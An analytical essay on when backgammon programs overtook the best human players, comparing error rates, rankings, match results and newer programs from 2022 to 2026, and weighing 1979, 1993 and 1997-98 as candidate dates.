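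Depreli's 2005 totals imply a smaller difference. Each program's total covers both sides of 500 games, or 1,000 sides, so JellyFish lost only (28.7 − 11.0)/1,000 = 0.018 points more per game through errors. He left out small errors and measured each error relative to the current stake, so his totals did not include the extra points lost when an error follows a double. GNU Backgammon may also have had luckier rolls in the 5,000 games.

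### The best people today

The Ultimate Backgammon Championship (UBC) gives one point for winning a match and another for having the lower error rate. Backgammon Galaxy's *UBC2026 Final* (2026) ranks players by their best tournament since 2020. Masayuki Mochizuki of Japan leads with an error rate of 2.11, from the 2021 final, followed by Thomas Kristensen with 2.34, and no one else is below 2.5. In the 2025 final, Zizka averaged 2.72 and Thomas Myhr 2.78 over twelve seven-point matches.

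These figures appear to be on the PR scale, though they come from Backgammon Galaxy's own rollouts, not from eXtreme Gammon. The players also include those whom other experts consider the strongest. In the vote for USBGF's *Giants of Backgammon* (2025), Mochizuki came first and Zizka second.

A player's best tournament usually looks better than his normal play. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB, 2024), which grants titles for low error rates, therefore requires players to declare their tournaments in advance, so they can't submit only their good matches. It also averages the PR over their most recent 300 points of match length. If Madsen's margin of 1.6 for a very strong player in a 17-point match shrinks with the square root of the match length, it would be about 0.4 over 300 points.

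No plausible correction for bias brings the human players level with the programs. GNU Backgammon did not grade its own choices to get its 0.35, which is still 2.4 below Zizka's average in the 2025 final. Bower guessed that the bias in favour of a similar program was 0.5 on Snowie's scale, which is close to PR. Even the phone version of eXtreme Gammon made less than a quarter of the errors Mochizuki made in his best tournament.

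The 2012 figures also allow a rough estimate of the gap in points. A total of 45.0 at a PR of 1.24 means that the study counted about 45.0 × 500/1.24 = 18,100 decisions, or 18 for each side in each game. The difference between Zizka's 2.72 and the best program's 0.11 is 2.61, so the gap is

2.61/500 × 18 = 0.094 per game, as a multiple of the current stake.

An error made after one double loses twice as many points, so the gap in actual points is probably between 0.1 and 0.2 points per game. This estimate treats Zizka's match errors as if he had made them in money play. At 0.15 points per game, the program would finish 100 games an average of 15 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 30, so Zizka would win about three in ten such sessions.

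### Have people improved?

People have learned from the programs, partly through books by Robertie and others, and opinion on some basic plays has reversed. For example, with an opening 6-4, a player can make the 2-point with checkers from the 8-point and the 6-point. A contributor to the newsgroup thread *AlphaZero*, which includes Chow (2017), recalled that players once considered this a beginner's move, whereas programs rate it as the best play or close to it.

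It is harder to say how much error rates have fallen. In Johanni's ratings of about 2001, 17 leading players averaged 3.93 on Snowie's scale. The 17 lowest figures in the UBC ranking, which uses PR, average about 2.8. The true improvement could be larger, because the same play usually gets a slightly higher number as a PR than on Snowie's scale. It could also be smaller, because Johanni used averages while the UBC list uses best tournaments, and a very strong player's PR over twelve seven-point matches has a margin of error of about 0.7. Johanni's figures also probably counted some plays as errors that a rollout would have cleared.

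Dirk Schiemann appears in both lists. He had the lowest rate in 2001, at 2.93, and scored 2.79 in a UBC qualifying event in 2020. The two scales differ, so he may have improved by a few tenths or not at all. He ranks eleventh in the later list, which suggests that other players have caught up with him.

Even less evidence exists for the 1970s, since nobody seems to have published modern error rates for a large set of matches from that time. The old openings show that the best players made some systematic mistakes, but each mistake lost at most a few hundredths of a point, so the openings cannot show how large their total error was.

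### New programs, 2022 to 2026

The leading programs have become so accurate that their ranking depends on the reference used to score them. Backgammon Galaxy compared them on 1,721 positions in which its users had blundered. It measured how far each program's equity estimate was from the result of a long rollout, in thousandths of a point.

| Program and setting | Distance from eXtreme Gammon's rollouts | Distance from GNU Backgammon's rollouts |
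|---|---|---|
| eXtreme Gammon, XGR++ | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| Backgammon Galaxy's deep rollout, based on GNU Backgammon | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| GNU Backgammon, 4-ply | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| BGBlitz, 5-ply | 67.1 | 65.2 |

Each of the top two programs scores better than the other when the answers come from rollouts by its own family of programs. The two sets of long rollouts differ from each other by an average of 17.0, almost as much as the best programs differ from either set. The test also measures only the accuracy of a program's estimates, and a program can choose good plays with inaccurate estimates, as TD-Gammon did.

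BGBlitz has since received a new network. BGBlitz (2026) reports PRs of 0.42 at 3-ply and 0.29 at 5-ply over 20 five-point matches. The sample is small and comes from the developer, but these results put the program in the same range as GNU Backgammon.

Other researchers applied methods from Go and chess to backgammon. Stochastic MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2022, plans using a model of the game that it learns instead of being given the rules. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes how it handles chance by splitting each turn into two steps. It first predicts the situation after the player's move but before the random event, then predicts the outcome of that event. According to Strehl, Stochastic MuZero played better than GNU Backgammon at 3-ply when it used large searches. However, it did not play money games with the doubling cube, and its developers did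 not compare the programs using equal amounts of computation.

At least four strong new programs appeared in 2026, and HedgeHog had the clearest result. Its developer, Lambooij, had its networks play GNU Backgammon's network over 10 million money games, with neither side looking ahead. The premium network, Colossus 2.0, won by 0.071 points per game, and the smaller Fox won by 0.032. The standard deviation due to luck over that many games is only 0.001 points per game, so both results are decisive. They show that HedgeHog's networks are better than GNU Backgammon's, but not that HedgeHog would beat GNU Backgammon using its normal search.

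Mark Young tested Christopher Whittington's Backgammon-NN against a stronger opponent, GNU Backgammon at 4-ply, in 1,000 eleven-point matches with dice generated from atmospheric noise. Backgammon-NN won 514–486, as reported in the thread for Whittington (2026), in *New Release*. Young gave a 95% range of 48.3% to 54.5% for its win rate and said that the test did not prove it was stronger. It also scored 432 more points than GNU Backgammon over the 6,188 games, or 0.07 points per game. By the money-play rule of thumb, that lead is 1.8 standard deviations, which is not enough to prove that Backgammon-NN was stronger either.

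Open Sage divides the game among 21 networks, and its developer, Higgins, reports that it plays about as well as eXtreme Gammon. Strehl cautions that this comparison uses fixed settings and ignores how much time each program needs. Open Sage, Backgammon-NN and a fourth newcomer, Madsen's Raccoon, all used GNU Backgammon to calculate their training targets. Their developers had tried self-play first, but the programs stopped improving well below the level they eventually reached.

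Strehl's own program, PureTD, is evidence that self-play does not have such a low limit. Like TD-Gammon, it learned only from its own games, but it had larger networks and a better training target. TD-Gammon moved each forecast towards the value after one actual roll. In a later phase of training, PureTD found the best play for each of the 21 distinct rolls and moved the forecast towards the weighted average of the resulting values, so the luck of a single roll did not affect the correction.

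PureTD also learned doubling from experience, treating an offer to double as another kind of move. PureTD without lookahead was substantially stronger in money play than GNU Backgammon and Open Sage looking one turn ahead, and at least 3.5 times faster. For networks of the same size, learning doubling directly worked better than adding Janowski's formulas afterwards. Strehl did not set out to build a complete program with search, so the results do not show that PureTD would beat eXtreme Gammon at its best setting.

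### Back games and other weak spots

The programs' low error rates were measured mostly on ordinary positions. Depreli took his positions from games between programs, which may play fewer back games than people do. Joseph (2011), a contributor to GNU Backgammon's mailing list, wrote that programs played back games poorly, "GNUBG especially".

The programs have the most trouble with superbackgames, in which one side has far more checkers back than usual. Chow described one with nine checkers back and the other six scattered around the board, trying to contain two of the opponent's. He wrote that nobody knows how to play such a position well and that the programs of 2017 were terrible at it. He also listed trouble with complicated efforts to trap a checker and with moving a long block all the way around the board.

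Back games require planning over many turns, which a short search cannot cover, and they are so rare in ordinary self-play that a network trains on few of them. In one extreme case from eXtreme Gammon's test of its narrowed search, the game lasted 71 moves for each side, and at one point a player had all fifteen checkers in the opponent's home board. Narrowing the search lost 0.652 points in that game, almost 200 times the average.

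Another player in Chow's thread remembered Dufaure de Citres saying that he could build a program much better at these positions, but it would play worse in normal ones. That would be a bad trade for a program meant to win matches. Back games are uncommon even when a player aims for them, so a person who steered towards them would usually give up equity trying to reach one. Chow thought a future program might learn to steer towards them profitably against eXtreme Gammon, even in matches as short as 15 points.

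### Has anyone solved backgammon?

The full game remains unsolved, and it has far too many positions for a table of exact answers. Even long rollouts are estimates, and Snowie 4 and eXtreme Gammon 2 each overturned some earlier rollout results. Chow noted that players of several games had confidently called their understanding nearly perfect and been badly wrong.

The doubling cube may also leave some positions without a defined equity. Money play has no limit on redoubles, and Strehl cites work on artificial positions in which it seems correct for the players to keep redoubling. Suppose the game has an even chance of ending on each turn, and the stake doubles whenever it continues. The chance of reaching each further turn halves while the stake doubles, so later turns count for as much in the average as earlier ones, and the sum does not converge. Nobody has formally proved that this happens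 under correct play, but if it does, even a perfect program could not calculate an equity for those positions.

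## In which year did programs pass the best human players?

Backgammon programs were much worse than good human players in 1975 and are better than the best ones today. The crossing date depends on the test:

| Test | Date | Result behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First win over a reigning champion | 1979 | BKG beat Villa 7–1 | A weaker player wins such a match about one time in three |
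| Experts' judgement of near-equality | 1993 | Robertie put TD-Gammon 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best people | It is an opinion, and experts disagreed |
| Fewer errors than one top player | 1993 or 1998 | Rollouts of the series against Robertie and Davis | An unidentified program, perhaps TD-Gammon itself, judged the errors |
| First place on a rating list shared with people | 1998 | Snowie led the rankings on the online server FIBS | Luck can move a rating by 100 points, and the list covered only one server |
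| Fewer errors than a group of top players | 2001 | Bower compared JellyFish with 17 leading players | Snowie, a similar program, judged the errors |
| A decisive score against top players | Not yet | JellyFish tied with Ballard and Senkiewicz over 600 games in 1997 | Nobody plays enough games |

### Opinions and error counts

In 1993 Robertie still thought TD-Gammon very slightly worse than the best human players, so his verdict is better evidence that the program had nearly equalled them than that it had passed them. Tesauro warned that an expert's assessment is partly subjective and may be inaccurate. An expert may also fail to recognise play that is better than his own. For example, in 1991 most experts would have marked a program down for splitting with an opening 4-1, a play they adopted a few years later.

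Error counts avoid that problem, but they require a reliable way to judge moves. TD-Gammon's margin over Robertie in 1993 was so small that bias in the rollouts could explain it. Its margin over Davis in 1998 was much wider, but each result covers only one opponent, so neither can show that the program was better than everyone.

Bower's comparison, published in 2001, covers many more people. He measured JellyFish 3.0, which was already on sale in 1997. If his figures are right, programs had passed the leading players by then, though nobody showed it until 2001. It is less certain that JellyFish had passed the very best of them, Dirk Schiemann, because generous allowances for bias and easier opposition bring its error rate close to his.

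Snowie 4 went on sale in October 2002. Its performance rating (PR) was 1.24, or 1.74 with Bower's allowance of 0.5 for bias. Even the higher figure is lower than Masayuki Mochizuki's 2.11, the best tournament figure on record for any person since 2020. Programs had therefore almost certainly passed the best human players by 2002. They may have done so as early as 1993, but the evidence for 1997 or 1998 is much stronger.

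### How long the climb took

Robertie's estimates of programs' average results against world-class players, in points per game, roughly show how much the programs improved. He put BKG at −0.3 to −0.4, TD-Gammon 1.0 at −0.20 to −0.25 and version 2.1 close to 0, while most commercial programs of the early 1990s were below −1. Error rates suggest that the best programs of 2012 would average about +0.1 to +0.2 against a player like Zdenek Zizka.

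Robertie did not place beginners on this scale, but if weak intermediates lose well over a point per game, beginners must lose more. The machine Cooke demonstrated in about 1975 played like a beginner. Programs for shared terminals existed a year earlier and may have been better, so the starting date could be off by a year or two.

Counting from 1975, programs took four years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human players if they got there in 1979, 18 years if in 1993, and 22 or 23 years if in 1997 or 1998.

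The shorter figure is badly misleading because progress was so uneven. If programs started at −1 ppg in 1975, which is a generous assumption, BKG gained about 0.65 ppg in four years, or 0.16 a year. Anyone extending that line in 1979 would have expected equality by about 1981. But the best program gained only another 0.1 ppg or so over the next twelve years. Tesauro's self-taught networks then made up the remaining 0.2 ppg in about two years.

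BKG's place on the scale is the least certain. It played few public matches, and Robertie was comparing it with the experts of the early 1990s, who knew more than Villa's generation. It may have been less than 0.3 ppg behind the players of 1979, but it was probably still behind, because Villa was right in seven of the eight disagreements that Berliner felt able to settle.

In the early 1990s, most commercial programs were weaker than BKG had been in 1979, and the best was about twice as far behind world-class players. Then JellyFish came out in December 1994, and Woolsey thought it was about as good as TD-Gammon. Players who knew only commercial programs therefore saw almost all of the second half of the improvement happen at once.

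### Why a first win comes too early

A player with a one-in-three chance of winning a match will win at least one of three matches with probability

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player had a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class player in a seven-point match. If a program of that strength had played the champion once a year from 1979 and never improved, it would have had a 70% chance of at least one win by 1981 and a 91% chance by 1984. Counting a program's first win as the moment it passed the best humans would therefore very probably have put that moment no later than the early 1980s, even without better programs.

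The test also counts only one kind of evidence. If BKG had lost to Villa, nobody would have concluded that programs could never beat a champion. People would have waited for the next match, and the one after that, until a program won. (BKG itself won at the first attempt, so nobody picked its win out of a string of defeats.)

Robertie's scale gives similar odds. If BKG was 0.35 ppg worse than Villa, it could expect to lose about 2 points over six games, while luck has a standard deviation of 3√6, or 7.3 points. BKG would therefore finish ahead about 39% of the time, close to Magriel's forecast before the match. A shop program that was one point per game worse than Villa would still finish ahead about 21% of the time. These figures are rough, but they show that a short match is a poor way to tell a strong program from a weak one.

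A longer series would have fixed this quite cheaply. For a player who is 0.35 ppg worse to have only a 5% chance of finishing ahead, the series needs N games, where

0.35N = 1.645 × 3√N, so N is about 200.

Robertie got through 31 games against TD-Gammon in most of a day, so Villa and BKG could have played 200 in about a week.

### Why a decisive score comes too late

The opposite mistake is to wait for a program to beat a top player by more than luck could explain. Tesauro noted that people play so slowly that a program can usually play only a few dozen games against them.

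In a match between the best program of 2012 and Zizka, the program would have an edge of 0.15 points per game. Its expected lead would reach two standard deviations only after 1,600 games, or 52 days at Robertie's pace. For a 90% chance of a decisive lead, they would have to play about 4,300 games, which would take more than four months without a day off.

The longest test against leading players was the one in Texas, at 600 games. A decisive score there would have been

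2 × 3 × √600 = 147 points.

With an edge of 0.15 points per game, the best program of 2012 would lead by 90 points on average, and its lead would reach 147 only about 22% of the time. A perfect program would do little better, because the 2012 program already loses so little through errors. Anyone who required a decisive score from a series of that length might therefore never see programs "pass" people, even if the programs played perfectly.

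JellyFish has one decisive score against a person. Version 2 led Bower by nearly four standard deviations, but he was not one of the best players.

Correcting for luck would make the over-the-board test practical. Montgomery estimates that it makes one game as informative as about 25 ordinary ones. The 600 games in Texas would then count as 15,000, reducing the margin of error from 0.24 ppg to 0.05. The 100 games against Davis would have a margin of 0.12, close to TD-Gammon's estimated advantage in that series. A luck-adjusted score would also avoid the main objection to error rates. Nobody seems to have published one for either series, though somebody must have recorded the moves in at least the Davis series, since analysts later rolled them out.

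### How published lists date the crossing

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) rated backgammon programs "superhuman" in a table of game-playing AI. He described BKG's win as the first by a program over a world champion in any game, but added that Berliner later attributed it to luck with the dice. He dated championship-level play to TD-Gammon in 1992 and wrote that programs had since far surpassed the best human players.

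That outline is fair, with two reservations. The year 1992 is slightly early, because the version Robertie judged nearly equal to the best players was the one he played in 1993, not the weaker one in Tesauro's 1992 articles. "Far surpassed" is true of errors, since the best setting of eXtreme Gammon 2 made about a twentieth as many as Mochizuki did in his best tournament, weighted by severity. It is less obviously true of results, as Zizka could still expect to win about three in ten sessions of 100 games.

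Bostrom did not say when between 1992 and 2014 programs passed the best human players, but some researchers had tried to predict it. Hsu (2013), in *Games solved*, reproduced two sets of forecasts from a 2002 survey by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck. The first set dates from 1990, when the best backgammon programs were BKG and Neurogammon. In it, Allis and colleagues predicted that by 2000 programs would be "over champion" at backgammon, meaning definitely better than the best human player. They put chess in a separate category for programs that would only equal the best human player.

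Judging by the error rates, the first forecasts seem to have been about right for backgammon, though "definitely" would still have been hard to defend in 2000. The second set, made in 2000 for 2010, puts backgammon in the same category. A game stays in that category until somebody solves it, so the placement doesn't show whether the forecasters thought programs had already reached that level.

Teaching materials were less consistent. A UC Irvine course timeline, *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), includes BKG's win over the world champion among the milestones in game-playing. An MIT course list, *Status of AI Game Players* (2004), puts TD-Gammon only near the level of the strongest grandmasters but Othello programs above any human. Tesauro had already claimed in *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) that TD-Gammon surpassed the best human players, so MIT's wording was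 cautious for its date. The list also leaves out the backgammon programs JellyFish and Snowie.

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated how long programs took to cross the range of human ability at several tasks. It seems to have no page on backgammon, but applying its methods for chess and draughts to the game gives answers about twenty years apart.

For chess, the group compared ratings. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rejects the win as proof that Deep Blue was the better player. The page dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the highest-rated person, Kasparov, had 2851. That comparison is valid only if computer and human ratings are on the same scale, but different organisations issue them.

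Backgammon has two equivalents, the error rate and the FIBS ranking. The error rate points to 1997 or 1998. The FIBS ranking covered people and programs playing in the same pool, and Snowie was in first place by August 1998. Both measures have faults, but they agree fairly well.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses match results against people to date the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. That method, applied mechanically to backgammon, gives 1979. It works better in draughts because the game has no dice, so a player who draws six games with the champion must be close to his level.

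The draughts page also shows a better way to treat an early win. In 1962 Arthur Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey did not win that title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won the event. AI Impacts counts the game only as evidence that the program had passed beginner level. BKG's win is stronger evidence because Villa was a much better player, but a single win should still count only as evidence of a minimum level.

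The choice of date matters most when people compare games. The figures below for other tasks are estimates by AI Impacts, including one from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

| Task | Years from beginner to top human level |
|---|---|
| Classifying images, from untrained to trained human level | 3 |
| **Backgammon, ending in 1979** | **4** |
| **Backgammon, ending in 1993** | **18** |
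| StarCraft, to high professional level | about 20 |
| **Backgammon, ending in 1998** | **23** |
| Go | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 38 |
| Chess | about 49 |

If backgammon programs passed the best human players in 1979, they seem to have done so almost as soon as anyone tried. If the later dates are right, it took about as long as in StarCraft and less than half as long as in chess. Chess took longer partly because its programs started earlier, reaching beginner level in the 1950s on much slower computers.

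### Should 1979 stay on the list?

The best argument for keeping 1979 is that BKG did win that year. A list of firsts should include the win if it is properly labelled, just as a list of sporting records can include wind-assisted wins. The win also reflected real progress, since BKG had covered roughly two-thirds of the distance from −1 points per game to equality.

The case against 1979 as the year programs passed the best human players is stronger. Berliner himself thought Villa was the better player. In 1982, Woolsey and Goulding still found the best programs clearly inferior to advanced intermediates. Matthew Ginsberg, who organised an exhibition of game-playing programs in 1997, told Science News (1997) that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level at any of the games on show, including backgammon. This was too sweeping, because Othello was also on show, and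 Woolsey and Goulding had written in 1982 that the best Othello player in the world was a computer. TD-Gammon 1.0, which was probably stronger than BKG, was still behind the best people in 1991.

Allen (2018), in *Mastering Games with AI*, called BKG's 1979 win historically but not statistically significant. Allen also lists TD-Gammon among the programs that were winning against world champions, but it narrowly lost all four of its recorded series against leading players. TD-Gammon still had a better claim than BKG to be the champion's equal, even though BKG won its match.
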